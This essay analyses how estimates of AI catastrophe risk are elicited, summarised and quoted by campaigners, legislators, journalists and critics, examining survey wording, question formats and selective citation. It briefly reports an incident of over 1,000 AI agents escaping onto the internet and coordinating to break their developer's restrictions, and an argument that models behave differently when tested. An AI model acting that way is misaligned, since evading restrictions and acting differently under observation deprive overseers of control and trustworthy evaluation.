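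Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as they would a safety warning about a plane. If Hubinger meant it as shorthand, he might almost as easily have said 7% or 20%, and an expected-loss calculation based on exactly 10% would be far too precise. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly concedes that people's p(doom) numbers may be nowhere near reality, but urges readers to treat them as a sign that experts are "reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency".

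That is a sensible way to read Hubinger, but someone who reports an emergency normally explains what is wrong, and the BBC noted that he didn't spell out how AI might wipe people out. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that tests can no longer show how they would behave unobserved. Other researchers can test that argument or look for flaws in it, whatever probability they attach to extinction, which they can't do with a percentage given without reasons.

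The post is also not evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger gave a worse event more than twice that chance, in less than half the time. Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority would, if true, give the insiders' view more weight, but it was only his impression of colleagues. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers with at least 20 years in the field were slightly less worried than the rest, though many of them have presumably never worked at a company like Anthropic.

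### Who gets quoted

One online commenter asked whether the BBC would also have published an Anthropic researcher's view that the chance was 0%. It almost certainly wouldn't have, because an insider who expects no catastrophe isn't news. Readers who get their estimates from headlines therefore see a sample skewed towards the frightening ones, even if every quotation is accurate.

The lists lean the same way. On Wikipedia's list, 13 of the 39 people, or a third, have estimates of at least 50%, not counting ranges that start lower. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, only 9% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability that high. The definitions differ, and the list includes bloggers and company founders as well as researchers, but a gap this wide probably also reflects who gets asked and who wants to answer. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five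 years is not an extreme position, and people in those circles are also the most likely to have a p(doom) ready.

A list can even prompt people to give more striking numbers. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate in Wikipedia's table runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%, and he gave the higher figure in a 2024 post that linked to PauseAI's list. The lower figure leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the higher one leaves it 1 in 100 million.

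People who think the risk is small often decline to give a percentage, as LeCun does, or reject the scenario. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three answered no. The article still opens with Hinton's 10–20%, and The Week's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025) reprinted it with that opening. Marcus, who couldn't think of a realistic way for AI to kill everyone, is on neither Wikipedia's list nor PauseAI's.

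## Experiments on question format and on audiences

The groups behind the published figures differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their estimates comes from how the question was asked. Asking the same people two versions of the question avoids this problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute did this with members of the public, their median estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

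### A list of rare events

As part of its tournament project, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks that the superforecasters and experts were judging. It found them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute's 2023 report on the tournament gives these medians:

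| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both drops are close to a factor of a million. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. An expected toll of 160 million would justify an enormous effort to prevent the disaster, while 270 is fewer deaths than many ordinary hazards cause.

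The institute's Ezra Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the original 2% had made him wonder whether he had learned anything by asking specialists, because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. But the follow-up found that a short list of examples can move people from 2% to almost nothing, so similar medians from other groups don't show that 2% is about right.

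However, the institute both showed people examples and switched them from percentages to odds, so nobody can tell which change lowered their answers. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples. It would also vary the examples, since a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may suggest that a tiny number is expected. A blank for a percentage may push people the other way, towards whole numbers between 1 and 99.

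The institute varied the list in later work. When it removed the rarest events, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. If they were only trying to convey that, "1 in 30 million" measures their beliefs no better than "2%" did, because they would have chosen whatever probability was lowest on the list.

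Still, people gave tiny answers even in the percentage format. The public's median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, without a comparison to the odds of being struck by lightning. It seems that many respondents could give a very small number when the deadline was close but had no settled answer for 2100.

### Is 5% a clumsy way of writing "almost zero"?

This experiment is one reason to suspect that the researchers who gave AI Impacts an answer of 5% meant something far smaller. Grace argues that they would have written 0 or 1 if they had. She also points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and she calls it "extreme and surprising". Even if the effect were common, including among people with a lot of mathematical training, the lower answers might not be more reliable.

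A large difference between the results of two question formats shows that at least one format gives bad answers, but not which one. Quoting 1 in 30 million as what the public "really" thinks is therefore the same mistake as quoting 2% without mentioning the follow-up.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker. It works well against the idea that researchers had a precise, tiny probability in mind and rounded it badly. But people may have no number in mind until somebody asks, and then make one up from whatever the question suggests. In that case, the same person could sincerely answer 5% or 0.0001%, depending on the question.

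Grace also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI would have come across such examples and become less worried. In her survey they were at least as worried as the other respondents. This is some evidence against a large effect among researchers, but people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it, which could hide a downward effect. Reading about AI for years is also quite different from seeing ten known probabilities immediately before answering.

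The examples would probably change superforecasters' answers less than the public's. Superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were evidently comfortable with one chance in a million. AI experts had mostly formed a view before the tournament began. But when Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute hadn't tried the examples on either group. The effect is so large that even a much weaker version would matter. Lowering the experts' 3% by a factor of only 100 would give 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' figure for the same question.

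### Checking the method on bee stings

Researchers can find out which format works better by trying each one on risks with known answers. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000.

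In this case, an example of a rare event raised the estimate at least fourteenfold and made it far more accurate, so such examples don't always lower estimates. But this is one guess by one person, and Karger stresses that he doesn't know whether examples help on average. Rodriguez could also use one cause of death to estimate the other, because she suspected that allergies to stings were more common than lightning strikes. Nothing on the list given to the public is related to extinction by AI in that way.

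Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, is leading a larger experiment along these lines. Karger said that, with a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had produced more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others. He suggests moving gradually from well-documented risks to less certain ones, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now. That would be a sensible way to choose a format for the next survey of AI researchers, though a method that works for lightning could still fail for an event that has never happened.

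### Polls that ask for words

Most opinion polls avoid these difficulties by not asking for a number. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of the resignation and warnings at Anthropic. Of 2,064 US adults, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.

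Those three groups add up to 63%, which the article rounds to "about two-thirds". Like the 47% of AI researchers who gave at least 10%, this is the share of people above a threshold, but here nobody knows what percentage the threshold stands for. The result also depends on the word "could", because a person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely to happen.

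Words for probability mean different things to different people. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes an early survey in which Sherman Kent found that 23 intelligence officers attached different numbers to expressions common in their own reports. Words for *risk* are even less precise, because they also reflect how bad the outcome would be. A 2% chance of rain is negligible, but a 2% chance that everyone dies could reasonably be called moderate, significant or intolerable.

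The way people describe a risk can differ greatly from the probability they give it. For example, in Karger's paraphrase of a podcast interview, the former regulator Lina Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

### How "likely" and "2%" can come from the same public

Suppose one poll finds that 53% of people think an AI catastrophe is likely, and another finds a median probability of 2%. If both polls asked the same people about the same event and deadline, and everyone used "likely" to mean more than 50%, the median would be above 50%, because more than half of the respondents would give a probability that high. So either some respondents use "likely" for much smaller probabilities, or the polls differ in their event, deadline or sample.

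The median estimate of extinction risk can be low even when a large minority of respondents think extinction is likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. Even if all of them had meant a probability of 60%, the median could still have been 2%, because the other 56% could all have given 2% or less.

The Politico poll is compatible with a low median for a different reason. In the poll, 37% of respondents chose "almost certain" or "significant" and the next 26% chose "moderate", so the median respondent saw a moderate risk. The typical answer is the same in both formats if that person would write 2% when asked for a number, but not if they would write 20%, and we can't tell from the poll which they would write.

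The deadline in a question also affects the answers. YouGov set no deadline when it asked about AI, but when it asked about human extinction from *any* cause within the next 100 years, only 34% thought it likely. People who expect AI to cause human extinction eventually may not expect it within that time.

Questions that ask for a number don't always produce a low median either. In earlier work by the research group Rethink Priorities, the most common answer to a question about extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, but the median was around 15%. That is more than seven times the median in the institute's survey for the same event and deadline. The institute's respondents were college graduates, which may explain part of the gap. Some people also write 50% when they have no idea, and enough such answers would raise the median.

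An opponent of regulation could therefore write that "the most common answer among Americans is about 1%", and a supporter could use the same results to write that "the typical American sees a 15% chance of extinction". A 2023 survey by the same group gives both sides more figures to quote. In that survey, 66% thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", but only 46% said so for the next fifty years. Asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Like the 3% in the University College London survey, the 4% includes only people who put AI first.

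Polls that mention "harm" are further still from a catastrophe probability. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days after the Politico poll, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A single fatal accident would justify that worry, so the public's median of 35% for LEAP's "major harm event" is closer to what CBS News measured than any figure for extinction.

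### Concern and support for a pause

In the Politico poll, 48% of respondents said AI is already "good enough" and development should be paused to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause. The gap was similar among Donald Trump voters, of whom 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause. Among Kamala Harris voters, the figures were 70% and 58%.

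CBS News concluded from a poll in the same week that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two polls needn't conflict, because someone who would like slower progress may pick a pause if the alternative is to keep building ever more advanced systems. Support for a policy depends on which options a poll offers, and this also applies to the survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured "slowing or stopping".

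The Politico poll came soon after the warnings from Anthropic, but a single poll can't show that those warnings caused the public's concern, since many respondents may have been just as worried in August. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings change minds by randomly assigning people to read different news headlines. The three online experiments had 10,800 participants. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate social harm such as bias, or as beneficial. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis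 afterwards.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but didn't make them less concerned about current harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. These results count against present-harm critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts the public. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Emma Hoes says that people don't necessarily lose sight of present dangers when they discuss distant ones.

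The study found no distraction effect, and it was large enough that it would probably have detected a substantial one, at least straight after participants read the headlines. If participants were divided equally among the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be about 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary).

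However, some critics worry less about readers than about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. A reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. As the overview notes, the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

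### Is extinction a good way to persuade people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives supporters of regulation a practical reason to question whether they should focus on catastrophe. It argues that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. It also argues that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and supports this with a test of messages on 1,063 people.

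The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the others include staff of the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They have an interest in advice that campaigners can use, though that also gives them a reason to find out what works. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline about the end of humanity can raise concern about that outcome for a few minutes without leading anyone to join a campaign or call a politician.

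Both studies compare kinds of message, and neither settles whether the size of a quoted probability matters. A reader who learns that researchers put the risk at 16% may become more worried than one who learns that they put it at 5%, or both may remember only that experts are worried. The AI Impacts results would be well suited to testing this. One random group could read that the average estimate was 16%, another that the median was 5%, and another that 47% of researchers gave at least 10%. All three statements describe the same 1,321 answers, so any difference in support for regulation would come from the choice of summary. A fourth group could read all three statements, to test whether fuller reporting cancels the effect.

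Evidence on the effect of arguments, as opposed to figures, is mixed. The median rose in the Harvard audience, which heard a talk of only about 13 minutes followed by questions and discussion, but no comparison group heard a different talk. Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument in the tournament barely moved either side. People with settled opinions seem hard to persuade, but the list of rare events suggests that newcomers may be easy to persuade in either direction.

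Officials may care less about the probability itself than campaigners assume. Karger cites research by Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz on why US intelligence agencies didn't build crowd forecasts into their internal reports, although the forecasts had proved accurate. Bureaucracy and poor incentives were part of the reason, but decision-makers also wanted the reasoning behind a forecast and weren't ready to "just take a number and run". Karger also wonders whether people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on a policy, such as making AI companies liable for damage. If so, much of the dispute over which probability to quote is irrelevant to the choice of policy.

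### Making small numbers readable

The format of an estimate affects the people who read it as well as those who give it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review that doesn't cover AI, warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form because readers may mistake a larger X for a higher risk. The public's two medians in the follow-up survey could be misread this way, since 1 in 30 million looks bigger than 1 in 15 million but is half as likely.

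For probabilities below 1%, the review suggests frequencies such as "5 in every 1,000", which avoid decimals, and it recommends giving a figure in more than one format. The tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI would benefit from this. Written as odds, they are about 1 in 263 for superforecasters and 1 in 33 for AI experts, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that the superforecasters were more worried. Writing them as "about 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" makes the correct order easy to see.

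## How supporters of regulation have quoted the figures

In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk about AI to heads of institutions and media organisations in three American cities. The transcript of the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, opens with the claim that 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that people will "go extinct from our inability to control AI". Others soon repeated it in articles, podcasts and conference talks, and a version of it reached the House of Lords in 2026.

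Harris and Raskin's number came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The median answer to its question about losing control of AI was 10%, so about half of the people who answered that question must have given at least 10%. Harris and Raskin got the arithmetic right but misstated who had answered and what outcome they had judged.

### From 162 answers to half a profession

Two other versions appeared within weeks. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote in the New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)". The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models. Tegmark (2023) wrote in the TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that half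 of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more.

| Version | Who saw at least a 10% chance | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey question | Half of 162 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control AI |
| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |
| New York Times essay | Half of "over 700" people | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems |
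| Tegmark's article | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | AI |

All three versions exaggerate who answered. Of the survey's 738 respondents, 162 answered this question. Harris, Raskin and Tegmark called them "AI researchers", and later in his article Tegmark wrote "all AI researchers". The New York Times essay limits the claim to people surveyed but describes them as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". That is more than four times the number who answered the question. The respondents had simply published papers at two conferences, and some were students.

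The talk and Tegmark's article also mention only extinction, but the survey didn't separate extinction from disempowerment. The "half" in "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" could therefore be well above the true share, even among respondents.

The third change, from a median to a threshold share, matters little, because "half gave at least 10%" and "the median was 10%" are almost the same fact. Leaving out the survey's other extinction question matters more. That question asked about AI advances in general and had a median of 5%, with fewer than half of the respondents giving 10% or more. The essay and Tegmark's article both omit the words about losing control, so their 10% figure appears to answer the general question.

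Tegmark may instead have used the survey's question about an "extremely bad" outcome, which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The omission would then be even easier to see, because AI Impacts' summary of the results gives the median of 5% just before the 48% figure.

The talk and Tegmark's article therefore both meet the test of selective citation. Each presents a 10% risk of extinction as the view of half the field, and including either the missing words about disempowerment or the missing 5% would weaken that claim. Harris and Raskin also had the fuller wording available, since their New York Times essay of 24 March 2023 included the disempowerment clause. On the same day, the podcast page for Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) listed the extinction claim without that clause as its first "major takeaway".

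The essay does better because it includes the full outcome and says "those surveyed". But it misquotes the number as "over 700" and describes the cause too broadly.

### Would you board this aeroplane?

Harari and his co-authors begin their essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. Raskin made the same comparison in an NBC interview, and the presenter, Lester Holt, replied, "Leave me at the gate!" NBC described the survey more carefully than its guests did. According to a partial transcript in *Video Link*, a forum post about the interview, the network reported that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which closely matches the wording of the survey question that produced the 48% result.

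The plane comparison, as an argument about expected loss, doesn't depend on choosing a favorable statistic. A sensible passenger would go by the mean, as in the earlier example of the engineers and the bridge, and the mean for the loss-of-control question in 2022 was 20.5%. Even if half of the engineers said 10% and the others said zero, the average would be 5%, and almost nobody would fly. So quoting the lower median would have made little difference to whether people should board.

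The comparison is weaker as a description of the experts, because engineers would have tests and crash records to base their estimates on. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects that nobody had yet built superintelligent AI or knew how to. He compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the dangers of a jumbo jet.

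This is a good reason to distrust the 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower. The Wright brothers might have guessed too low as easily as too high, and a passenger who learned that the engineers were only guessing probably wouldn't feel safer.

Harari and his co-authors also leave out the time frame. A flight lasts a few hours, whereas the survey question had no deadline. If respondents had meant a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, the risk in any one year would be about 0.1%. That is still alarming when everyone's life is at stake, but it would leave decades to make AI safer, while a passenger about to board has no such time to make the plane safer.

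Refusing to board also requires little sacrifice, while halting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits. The essay acknowledges that AI might help defeat cancer, but argues that no benefits would matter if the foundations of society collapsed. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and a cure for cancer is likely could reasonably disagree.

Axios offered a better version in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% within a decade. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the *next generation* of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. As in Hubinger's case, the danger is in a future product and the estimate comes from one named company's safety chief. But the analogy still suggests that the chief has an engineer's evidence for the number.

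Tegmark's comparison has the same weakness. He asks readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Astronomers could base such an estimate on the asteroid's size and measured orbit and improve it with each new observation, but AI researchers had nothing similar to measure.

### Who corrected the claim

Sundin, who writes as "the Angry Optimist", published one of the more detailed corrections. He set out both extinction questions with their medians and rightly pointed out that campaigners had chosen the one "where the risk assessment is twice as high". But his main objection, that the question had a response rate of 4%, is wrong. He compared the 162 people who answered it with all 4,271 people contacted, and as AI Impacts explains, most respondents never saw this version of the question.

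Sundin also reports that 81 of the 162 respondents gave 10% or more. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* takes the same number from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who fact-checked the claim. The 81 seems to be half of 162 rather than a count of the answers. If exactly 81 people had given 10% or more, the median would normally have been a little lower than 10%, so the true number was probably at least 82. Techdirt contrasts those 81 people with the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world. But the small number matters less than whether the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

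The "extremely bad" question drew more answers, 559 according to Sundin, and 48% of those respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so it was also sound to say "about half of the respondents".

Some of the corrections came from people who share Tegmark's fears. In an online discussion of his article, one reader called the claim misleading because it was true only of respondents, who were 17% of those contacted. Another doubted that a higher response rate would change the result but agreed that people should mention the rate. A different essay on existential risk originally referred to "48% of researchers". Readers objected, including one who defended the survey's design, and the essay's author changed the wording to make clear that the figure came from a survey.

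The same thing happened when Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, presented the next one, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), to an audience largely sympathetic to her concerns. In the comments, a reader praised the work but doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, since researchers who weren't worried might not have opened it. Other readers gave that comment 63 points. Public criticism from allies is to the movement's credit, but few people who heard the talk or read TIME will have seen it.

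### The press release of January 2024

AI Impacts, like campaigners, shortened the description of the outcome when it published its 2023 results in January 2024. It headlined its press release with a 5% chance of "human extinction" and compared the mean of 16% to Russian roulette.

The release gives the median in its headline. Its comparison to Russian roulette, which carries a risk of about 17%, fits the mean. The median respondent's 5% would correspond to a revolver with 20 chambers, so a reader who remembers only the revolver will think the typical researcher's estimate is about three times as high as the survey found.

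The headline fails the test because it leaves out part of the event. All three extinction questions included severe disempowerment, and restoring it would weaken a claim about human extinction. The fuller version needs only two more words. In a post on X on 4 January, reproduced by DailyAI, AI Impacts gave a median of 5% or more for "human extinction or similar" and added that about a third to a half of respondents gave over 10%. Even this careful post uses "over 10%", although the published shares include people who answered exactly 10%.

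Journalists mostly repeated the short version. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* adds in its first sentence that AI would "become uncontrollable", but the question about losing control had a median of 10%. Leaving out disempowerment made Gizmodo's claim more frightening, although using the 5% figure for loss of control made it less so.

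According to BreezyScroll, Grace finds researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" far more informative than the precise figures they give. A headline based on that view would have reported how many researchers put the risk at 5% or 10% or more.

### A speech in the House of Lords

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the British government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who supported a moratorium and binding international regulation, said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as human extinction (Hansard, 2026).

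"A majority" could be correct for only one of the survey's three relevant questions, and barely. The share was about half on the loss-of-control question, 48% on the "extremely bad" question, and below half on the general question. None asked specifically about superintelligence. But "as bad as human extinction" is better than "extinction" because it allows for disempowerment. Grace and colleagues use almost the same phrase in the abstract of their paper on the 2023 survey, so Strasburger may have mixed up the two surveys.

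He was also using old figures. By the time he spoke, the 2023 results had been public for two years, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance had fallen to 38%. The share for the loss-of-control question was still just over half. A speaker could use either survey to support the claim of "a majority", but only by choosing the loss-of-control question and ignoring the others, so the speech meets the test of selective citation.

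Strasburger added that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% chance of existential catastrophe. He didn't name the reviews, so listeners couldn't tell which experts, events or deadlines the range referred to. He then argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Someone who accepts that comparison would reach the same conclusion from the 5% median, so his argument didn't need the range or the doubtful claim about a "majority".

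### Hinton's number in a bill

Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders included a catastrophe probability in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and electricity costs. Its opening findings, which explain why Congress should act, quote Geoffrey Hinton's belief in a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out".

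The findings quote Hinton accurately, and Sanders plainly wasn't collecting the most alarming numbers. Hinton had already put his own impression, before allowing for other people's views, above 50%. The findings also quote Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, but leave out Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly and Musk's 20% chance of annihilation. Six of the ten entries in the same list concern jobs, and Hinton's is the only one that gives a probability.

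The complaint about the missing deadline is fairer. In September 2026, when Sanders arranged for Hinton to brief senators, Common Dreams reported the 10–20% as a chance of extinction "within three decades". Hinton has also given the range without a deadline, so it isn't clear that Sanders removed one. If he did, the quotation would be selective, because legislators have more time to respond to a risk spread over thirty years than to the same risk over ten.

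Readers of the bill may also take Hinton's estimate as a finding about the risk. The estimate is in a list of warnings introduced by "Congress finds that", so the finding is strictly that Hinton gave the estimate, not that it is right. The bill doesn't mention that many other researchers give much lower estimates. The same-source test doesn't detect this omission, because those estimates came from other people.

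### Warnings without a number

Sanders used probabilities much less in his campaign for a ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the legislation on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, contains no catastrophe probability. It argues from incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

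After Hubinger, an insider, gave his estimate of more than 10%, Sanders said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Casar called the situation an emergency and asked for hearings. Neither used Hubinger's figure in these statements.

Some supporters imply a far higher probability than Hubinger's. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an endorsement from Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. He said that on the current path, the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". That suggests a probability above 50%, or at least above that of any other outcome he had in mind. Scholz was giving his own opinion, so he wasn't quoting anyone selectively. But a list of endorsers shows only that some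 employees of AI companies hold such views, which were rare in the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out the destruction "or disempowerment" of humanity. The AI Impacts question similarly covers extinction or disempowerment, so the bill's sponsors have no need to shorten it. Leaving out disempowerment would make the figure less relevant to their bill.

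An online petition from the same month, Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026), quotes a warning without giving a probability, the speaker's name or the context. It reports that an Anthropic researcher, asked whether AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, called the possibility "frighteningly real". Irreplaceable then asks whether hearing this makes readers more worried. Without a figure, nobody can accuse Irreplaceable of choosing one selectively, but readers also can't tell whether the researcher meant 1% or 60%.

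ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supported the Lords debate in which Strasburger spoke, but it quotes figures more carefully on its website than he did in his speech. Its *AI Industry Leaders* quotes Musk's answer when Senator Ted Cruz asked about robots annihilating humanity, "20% likely, maybe 10%". It also gives the date, March 2025, and the time frame Musk then gave Cruz, five to ten years. It includes the lower number, although the higher one alone would have served the campaign better. It also quotes Musk's estimate from a month earlier of an 80% chance of a good outcome, next to his 20% chance of annihilation.

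The page is still a one-sided collection of warnings, as visitors to a campaign website would expect, but both of these Musk quotations include the qualification as well as the number.

### How much the usual defences excuse

A supporter of regulation could defend quoting "half gave at least 10%" as a reply to the belief, still common in 2023, that only a few eccentrics feared an AI catastrophe. The share of respondents above a threshold addresses that belief better than a median does. This defence holds even if the survey mostly attracted worried people. On the "extremely bad" question, 48% of 559 respondents is about 268 people. If everyone else AI Impacts contacted had put the risk below 10%, those 268 would still be about 6% of the total, which is far less than half but more than a few eccentrics.

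The defence therefore works much better for the New York Times essay's "half of those surveyed" than for "half of AI researchers". The essay overstated the number of respondents, but correcting that mistake would barely affect the case that concern is widespread. Harris and Raskin's talk and Tegmark's article depend on the broader claim about AI researchers, which the survey can't establish.

Expected loss is calculated from a mean, so supporters have a good reason to quote one, as AI Impacts did when it compared the risk to Russian roulette. But this doesn't justify calling the outcome extinction. If some of the 16% covers futures in which people survive under the control of machines, expected deaths are lower than a reader of the release would calculate.

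Supporters can also say, fairly enough, that a short message has no room for a methods section. The whip in the Lords debate reminded members that they had four minutes each, and a talk that opened with response rates and question wordings would lose its audience. But most of the missing information would have taken only a few words. Harris and Raskin's claim on the podcast page has 22 words. This version has 28:

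> Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2022 survey question gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI will end or permanently disempower humanity.

This wording corrects the description of the respondents and the outcome, and it is still alarming. It omits the 5% median for AI advances in general, which a longer article like Tegmark's could have added in a sentence. Strasburger could have said "about half" instead of "a majority", which would have corrected his speech without making it longer.

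## How opponents of regulation and other critics have quoted the figures

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, did not need to quote a low probability to answer the warnings of September 2026. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says, "I think this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.

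None of these arguments depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People do quote low figures, but the clearest examples come from journalists, bloggers and critics who want more regulation. A different pattern might appear in the testimony against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in industry groups' campaign material.

### Opposing regulation without a number

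Even a correct accusation about someone's motives is no evidence about the risk, because an orchestrated resignation could still come with an accurate warning. Sacks's point about permission is better, because a company that really expects a disaster has a reason to stop whether or not the law requires it. But a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, so it could sincerely want a rule for everyone and keep building in the meantime.

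The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the idea that AI could cause human extinction. AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* quotes his June 2023 claim that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". The website lists his estimate as "very unlikely", but labels this an estimate by its editors. It does the same for Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had called the subject a "completely bonkers distraction", which is a view about priorities. Anyone who cites the list for either man's probability is citing the editors' estimate.

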